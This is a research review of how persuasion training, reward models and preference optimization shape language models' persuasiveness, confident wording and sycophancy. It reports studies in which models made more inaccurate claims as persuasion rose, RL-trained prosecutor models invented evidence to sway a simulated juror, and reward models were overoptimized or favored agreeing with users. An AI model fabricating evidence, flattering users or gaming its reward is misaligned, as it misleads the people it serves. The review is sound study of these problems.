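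The prompt also affected how far opinions moved. The team randomly assigned one of eight strategies to each conversation. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values, was less persuasive than that basic instruction. Adapting the argument to information about the participant added only 0.4 points.

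These gains fit the account of optimization as reweighting. The small Llama model could already write the more persuasive replies, and the reward model only had to select them from a dozen drafts. Selection added much less to commercial models, 0.6 points on top of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the reward model had less to choose from because those models' replies were more alike. Shapira and colleagues' formula implies the same limit, since selection can't amplify a feature that doesn't vary.

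### More claims and less accuracy

GPT-4o extracted the factual claims from the conversations, and a version of it with web search rated each one for accuracy. On a sample of messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but accuracy usually fell where persuasion rose.

| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
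|---|---|---|
| Llama models: select replies with the reward model | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama models: imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o: March 2025 version instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |

The more persuasive models seem to have changed opinions mainly by making more claims. Across the eight prompts, each extra claim in a conversation went with another 0.3 points of persuasion. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, up from fewer than 10, and the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

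The number of claims explains less of the gain from the reward model. Using it to select replies added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.3 points per claim would account for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points gained. The 0.3 figure comes from comparing prompts and may not apply here, but selection probably also depended on something other than the number of claims.

False claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B to use made-up information, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points but persuasion did not increase. Across all conditions, conversations with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the team controlled for the total number of claims. They therefore lean towards treating the errors as a byproduct. However, rewarding a model for changing minds does nothing to discourage false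 claims.

Making models more persuasive can still produce many inaccurate claims as a byproduct. The team used machine learning to identify the combinations of model, prompt and training that should persuade most. In those conversations, people's opinions moved 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. The model made 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate. That is about seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

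### Persuasion and approval as different targets

These experiments show that post-training can increase persuasive effect. They don't show that ordinary preference training does, because the reward model predicted persuasion itself and every model had instructions to persuade. If b₀ is how strongly someone agrees with a position before an answer and b₁ is how strongly they agree afterwards, the two kinds of training reward different things:

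persuasion reward = b₁ − b₀

approval reward = how strongly the rater prefers this answer to another

Suppose a user believes that rent control lowers rents, and a model has to argue against it. The persuasion reward is positive only if the user becomes less confident in that belief. An approval reward may be highest for an answer that agrees with the user, but such an answer would leave the belief unchanged (b₁ = b₀) or strengthen it. Approval training could therefore make a model worse at changing minds even as it learns to write more confidently. When the user has no opinion yet, the two rewards are more likely to favor the same answers.

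Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tested preference optimization as a separate stage, though they too used data about persuasion. They started from a released chat version of Llama 3.1 8B that other developers had altered to refuse fewer requests. Because it still refused to write persuasive text, they trained it first on conspiracy websites and then on persuasive arguments. The last stage, preference optimization, used pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed readers' opinions more. They used a variant of DPO that trains the model toward a fixed gap in relative probability between the two arguments instead of widening the gap indefinitely.

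The team randomly assigned 835 Americans to read texts from one of these three versions, texts from GPT-4, or neutral texts. The texts covered ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny. Training on persuasive arguments increased opinion change by 0.30 standard deviations over the conspiracy-trained version, and preference optimization added only 0.03.

With about 167 people in each group, the 95% interval around that 0.03 runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.25, so a useful gain remains possible. The preference stage may also have changed the model very little, since its learning rate was at least ten times smaller than any the team tried for the persuasive fine-tuning. GPT-4's texts had no more effect than the neutral ones, whereas a single GPT-4o message moved Hackenburg and colleagues' participants by 6 points, so the experiment may not have been sensitive enough to detect modest differences.

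Imitation helped in Dalmiere and colleagues' experiment but not in Hackenburg and colleagues', perhaps because the studies started with different models. Hackenburg and colleagues began with models already tuned for conversation, while Dalmiere and colleagues measured the gain over a model that had just learned to imitate conspiracy websites. Some of that gain may have come from undoing the effects of the website training.

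Reinforcement learning gives a model more room to find new tactics than choosing among a dozen replies does. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained two small Qwen models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, with another Qwen model as the juror. The prosecutor's reward was the change in the juror's stated probability of convicting over three rounds of argument, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

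The models playing the prosecutor were supposed to use only the evidence on record. Before training, they made up about one piece of evidence per trial against a skeptical juror. After 100 training steps, they made up more than six, and the juror's belief moved by 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1. Before training, it had moved by 0.49 with the smaller model and 0.37 with the larger one. The trained models also invented more facts in two settings they had not been trained on, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

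Inventing evidence, distorting real evidence and pressuring the juror were among the tactics most strongly correlated with changes in the juror's belief. Logical argument also had a positive correlation, but the reward didn't distinguish between honest and dishonest persuasion. Some of the dishonesty may not have been deliberate, because the models became worse at recognizing their own inventions during training. Penalizing dishonest tactics, combined with guidance on acceptable ones, gave the best balance between persuasion and honesty.

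No people took part in these trials. One tactic that became more common was writing "I urge you to update your belief", which may work better on a language model than on a person. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, made-up information didn't help Llama persuade human participants, so trials with simulated jurors may overstate how much a model gains by lying to people.

### When an opponent argues the other side

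The prosecutor also had no defense lawyer to point out that the evidence was missing. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that an opponent can reverse the effect of persuasiveness on accuracy. They used hard questions about science fiction stories, each with one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. The models that argued could read the story, but the judges could not.

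In a debate, two models defended opposite answers for three rounds. In what Khan and colleagues call consultancy, a single model defended one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question the model. A tool marked which quotations came from the story. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer.

| Judge | No help | One consultant | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
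| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

To make the models more persuasive, the researchers generated up to 16 versions of each argument and kept the one another model rated most convincing, or had the original model revise its argument after criticism. Judges chose the right answer more often as the debaters became more persuasive, but less often as the consultants did.

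The arithmetic shows how both can happen. With a single consultant,

judge accuracy = 1/2 + (acceptance when right − acceptance when wrong) / 2

Suppose judges accept a consultant's answer 80% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong, the second figure being the false approval rate. Their accuracy is then 70%. If a more persuasive consultant raises these rates to 90% and 70%, accuracy falls to 60%.

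In a debate between two copies of one model, only the gap between the two sides matters. Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If a model's rating is A points higher when it defends the right answer,

judge accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−A/400))

An accuracy of 76% corresponds to an advantage of about 200 points. Accuracy rose because the models improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. If they had improved equally at both, accuracy would not have changed. The difference may be due to opponents being able to expose a weak case.

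Khan and colleagues suggest a reason for the opposite result with consultants. All their models had been through RLHF, which may have left them already good at arguing for correct answers but poor at arguing for incorrect ones, so further optimization had more room to improve the arguments for incorrect answers. If so, ordinary preference training may have made these models better at defending correct answers in particular, but the study included no base models to check this.

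The result gives only limited support for persuasive models in general. Khan and colleagues varied the debaters' persuasiveness only for language-model judges, and used human judges to compare debate with consultancy. They also expect debate to work less well without a way to verify quotations, because a debater could invent a different story. They improved the arguments by selection and revision rather than training. They mention a 2023 project by Radhakrishnan that trained debaters with reinforcement learning, but in single-turn debates without human judges.

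Someone asking a chatbot for advice is usually like a judge who hears from one consultant, with nobody arguing the other side. The advantage of arguing for the truth then seems to depend on what the user already believes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that models argued for true and false answers equally well when people were unsure. Arguments for false answers did relatively worse against people who were already confident in the truth. But people gave only 21% of their initial answers with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong. Arguing for the truth also helped models less than it helped human persuaders.

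### How persuasive current models are

Newer chat models are more persuasive than skilled people in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with several groups of human persuaders. One group was 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points. The models, which were told to argue with information, moved opinions 4.6 points further.

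The researchers then made a model write messages about as long as a debater's and take about as long to reply. Its average message length fell from 294 words to 55, and its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The debaters had by then practiced against the AI, and the model no longer had an advantage over them.

The number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion much better than firm wording did, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The models used fewer words of strong conviction and fewer hedges than the human persuaders, and adjusting for both left the models' persuasive advantage intact. Participants hardly noticed inaccuracy, as the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that it had "lied or made things up".

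These results suggest that approval training could make models more persuasive even without rewarding persuasion. Singhal and colleagues found that PPO more than doubled the length of answers on one dataset, and longer answers have room for more claims. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than word count did, so answers would become less persuasive than their added length suggests if preference training only padded them. The 2026 experiments can't test this idea because they compared finished chat models with people, not with earlier versions of the same models.

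The models' advantage also held in a separate experiment where each participant could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence over a control conversation, compared with 7 pence for talking to professional fundraisers.

Most of the change in opinion faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the model nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

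## How the effect changes with optimization strength and model size

Most experiments so far compare a model before and after preference training, so they can't show whether the effect grows in proportion to the amount of training or whether more training would undo the benefits. Raters' choices usually carry some information about quality, so mild optimization can make answers both better and more rhetorical. Stronger optimization keeps raising the reward model's score, but past some point the answers get worse.

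### Where quality peaks

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured where this turning point lies. Collecting human ratings at every level of optimization would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true reward. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers according to which answer the gold model scored higher, and trained smaller reward models on these comparisons. They then optimized instruction-tuned GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models and tracked both the smaller models' scores and the gold model's scores.

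They measured distance from the starting model as d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence. The true reward, counted from zero at the start, followed one curve for best-of-N and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-N: true reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d × (a − b × log d)

Here a reflects how quickly quality improves at first, and b reflects how quickly the gains disappear. Both depend on the reward model and the method. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a / 2b, and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). The formula for the reinforcement learning curve fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

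For best-of-N, the KL divergence follows directly from the number of drafts:

KL = log N − (N − 1) / N

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25, which are invented values.

| Drafts | KL | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Going from 4 drafts to 147 improves the answers, but by 60,000 drafts about a third of the gain is lost. The trained reward would keep rising, since Gao and colleagues found that it eventually grew roughly in proportion to d. They chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

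Random error in the reward model can't explain the decline. If the trained reward were true quality plus independent error, both normally distributed, then

gain in quality = gain in trained reward × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If quality and the reward model's error had equal variances, half of each gain in the reward model's score would be real, and quality would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, they had seen optimized models write very long answers when short ones would have been better. Firm wording could cause the same problem if good answers in the training comparisons usually had it.

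Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but the size of the model being optimized mattered less than the team expected. The team tested only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter model started at a higher level and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one. Quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence in both, and the gap between the reward model's score and the true reward was also nearly the same.

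KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-N did for the same improvement. In these experiments, a KL penalty had the same effect on true reward as stopping training early, though the team warns that this may depend on the settings they used.

### What the "true" reward leaves out

The gold model was trained on human comparisons, so any style that misled the original raters could count as real quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out this kind of error, where raters choose answers that only appear to be what they want.

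In one example, they asked a model what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 drafts was the right answer, "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. The best of 30,000 was an elaborate wrong answer describing a pothole as a structural vulnerability that lets in water, which the gold model scored higher, at 0.55. One riddle is weak evidence, but accuracy could peak well before the "true" reward does.

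Later studies have mostly kept the same design. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that nearly all earlier work used synthetic rewards because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to keep up with training. It also includes a test with GPT-4o as the judge in place of people, which introduces the judge model's biases.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and asked how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Under simplifying assumptions, including that true rewards are independent and normally distributed, they prove that

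gain in true reward ≤ s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where s is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise the limit. More data raises it only slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 37%.

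Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of the amount of data by choosing the best of up to 8,192 answers from a released Qwen3 chat model. The highest true reward they reached grew with the amount of data roughly as predicted, even when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels. They leave tests with human preferences and actual training for future work.

Collecting new comparisons during training can also reduce overoptimization, because the reward model is then trained on the kinds of answers the language model has begun to write. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimization decreased with each round of collection, although the improvement leveled off after three rounds. The study again used a model to supply the "true" reward.

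Results for DPO follow a similar curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse. Smaller models, and models held closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. This suggests that a model under mild optimization learns the easiest cues first and learns better ones only when it has more room to change.

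Stronger optimization can also amplify features other than assertiveness. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Optimizing a language model more strongly for that reward would make it more apologetic.

### Agreement with users, by size and training

Researchers have not measured assertiveness across many training strengths and model sizes, but they have measured sycophancy this way. The best-known result comes from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022), which the blogger nostalgebraist summarizes in *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size*. In a typical prompt, a user introduces herself as a language researcher, says her field is making good progress, and asks whether the model agrees that most recent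 work is on the wrong track. Anthropic's larger models sided with the user much more often. The number of RLHF steps made little difference, and the pattern appeared even at zero steps.

This favors the elicitation view, since it suggests that large models learn to predict an agreeable assistant before any preference training. But nostalgebraist found it odd that a base model would predict this so confidently without more context, and ran one of the same tests on OpenAI's models in 2023. The original davinci agreed with the user 53.7% of the time and the newer davinci-002 53.5%, when chance would give 50%. Agreement did not rise with size among the base models. A reply to nostalgebraist's post reported 56.7% for the base version of GPT-4.

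The replies also proposed explanations for the conflict. Perez asked whether nostalgebraist had averaged the probability of the agreeing answer instead of counting how often that answer was the more likely one. Neither switching measures nor restoring a phrase missing from the prompt changed the results much. Another commenter suggested that Anthropic's "zero steps" model might already have been trained to imitate a polite, helpful assistant, though part of the paper's wording suggests it was a true base model. Different pretraining data could also explain the conflict, since people on some websites agree with each other far more than on others.

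In newer studies with open checkpoints, much of the increase occurs after pretraining but before preference optimization. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked SmolLM3, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 through their training stages and found that overall sycophancy rose from the base to the final model in all three. For SmolLM3, most of the rise came in midtraining, and preference optimization added nothing. For Tülu 3, most of it came in supervised fine-tuning, and DPO added 7.2 percentage points, mainly on philosophy topics. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, by contrast, found that the sharpest rise in OLMo 3.1 32B came at the DPO stage.

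The results also depend on how sycophancy is defined. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, emotional validation and indirectness rose sharply at supervised fine-tuning in every model family, while accepting the user's framing was already common in the base models. The base models also often gave up correct answers under pressure, and did so more often than the supervised fine-tuned versions. Some of the base models' replies were malformed, which makes their scores less certain. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), which covers 741 checkpoints, cites a study in which base models rarely dropped a correct answer when the user merely challenged it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) also describes the evidence on base models as conflicting.

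Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, fine-tuned Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter Llama on the preferred answers in Anthropic's HH data, then applied PPO or DPO. The models' stated agreement with 1,152 stereotyped statements rose from below 40% to above 80%, and their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell by an average of 25%. Supervised fine-tuning caused most of both changes.

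Li and colleagues suggest that the training made models more inclined to agree with users, but the same scores could come from models that had learned to say yes to everything or had become more prejudiced. As with LIMA, human approval had already influenced the choice of example answers, so it could still be the source of a large change at the imitation stage.

Agreement is also a poor proxy for persuasive style, since a persuasive model may have to contradict the user. The two appeared at different stages in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. In nostalgebraist's test, text-davinci-002 was already sycophantic, much more so than text-davinci-001. But in Zhou and colleagues' counts, text-davinci-002 still hedged more often than it expressed certainty, and only text-davinci-003 expressed certainty more often than it hedged.

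### Larger models and single messages

The best evidence on how model size affects persuasiveness comes from an experiment that did not vary preference training. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 22 open base models, from 70 million to 72 billion parameters, on the same 10,000 instruction examples. They also tested two commercial models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten political issues, such as abolishing the electoral college. The 25,982 American participants read one of these messages, a message written by a person, or nothing, and then rated how much they agreed with the position.

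A model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale. The fitted slope was 1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm of model size, so a model ten times larger would gain about 2.9 points and one twice as large about 0.9. But the two commercial models were not significantly more persuasive than a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. The best-fitting curve was even flatter for the largest models, and implied that a tenfold increase from the 300 billion parameters assumed for the commercial models would add less than 1 point.

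Much of larger models' advantage may come from completing the task more reliably. The team scored each message on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. When they adjusted for this score, the effect of size shrank toward zero and was no longer statistically significant. The best models already had perfect scores, so they could not become more persuasive by improving on this measure. Message length, readability, and the proportions of moral and emotional language did not significantly predict how persuasive a model was.

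The team stresses that this explanation is tentative, because they did not assign task completion at random and models that complete the task may also have some other ability the team didn't measure. The prompts also kept messages to similar lengths, which limited any advantage from making more claims. In the team's later conversation experiments, where models could write more, persuasion continued to rise with pretraining compute.

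A pilot study for the experiment is more relevant to preference training. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of Llama 2 7B on different public instruction datasets and compared them with Meta's chat version, which had also been through RLHF. Among 2,325 participants, the four versions did not differ significantly in how much their messages changed opinions.

This pilot is one of the few studies to compare how well imitation-trained and preference-trained versions of the same base model persuade people, and its results favor the elicitation view. But with only a few hundred people per version, it could have missed a modest difference. Every version was also told to persuade in about 200 words, so the pilot provides little evidence about whether Meta's training made the model more persuasive by default.

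### What the three views predict about strength

Under the selection view, a model's wrong answers should become more persuasive in style as optimization gets stronger. Under the elicitation view, most of the change should come early, and the effect should level off once the model has settled into a style it could already produce. Under the verification view, strong optimization should reduce mistakes on tasks that raters can check and make mistakes more polished on tasks they can't.

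The earlier worked example shows how hard it is to tell these predictions apart. Its answers start out correct half the time and assertive a fifth of the time. The table varies β, where a larger β means stronger optimization.

| β | Share of wrong answers that are assertive (either reward) | Wrong and assertive, as a share of all answers: only style rewarded | Wrong and assertive, as a share of all answers: style and correctness rewarded |
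|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 33% | 17% | 11% |
| 2 | 65% | 32% | 8% |
| 3 | 83% | 42% | 4% |

At every optimization strength, the share of wrong answers that are assertive is the same under both rewards, so this measure can't distinguish the selection view from the verification view. Even the reward for both qualities slightly increases assertive mistakes before reducing them, so a study of very light training could be misleading.

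Leveling off is also weaker evidence for the elicitation view than it seems, because at β = 5, 97% of answers would already be assertive and the share could hardly rise further under any reward. A measure without a ceiling, such as answer length or the number of claims, would be a better test.

The results for length partly support both views. Park and colleagues found that answers lengthened rapidly early in DPO training, which looks like early saturation, but weaker KL penalties produced even longer answers, as the selection view would predict. The researchers did not measure length separately for wrong answers.

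Huang and colleagues came closer to testing how optimization strength affects errors. They trained Mistral 7B with DPO under three KL penalties and asked each version the factual questions from their main comparison. As the penalty weakened, calibration error and the number of confident wrong answers rose steadily. With the weakest penalty, the model gave 1,701 confident wrong answers, or 7.6% of the total. A modified form of DPO kept the number between 1,591 and 1,599 at all three settings, so the extra harm from strong optimization was fairly small. These figures also concern the model's internal probabilities, not the wording of its answers.

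No one seems to have published a study that varies the KL penalty or the number of preference steps and then counts strengtheners and weakeners in wrong answers. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) describes a suitable set of models, trained on summaries and Anthropic's HH dialogues with a range of penalties. The paper suggests that its method and PPO might produce answers of different character, but it tests this by asking a judge model which answers are better. The judge's preference can't show whether the winning answers were more accurate, longer or more firmly worded.

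Experiments that changed the reward support the verification view better than those that changed optimization strength. Wen and colleagues compared rewards for approval with rewards for correctness, but reported human evaluations only for the models before and after training. Shapira and colleagues varied strength by changing the number of drafts, but they grouped prompts by whether the reward model scored agreement higher, not by how easily a rater could check the answer.
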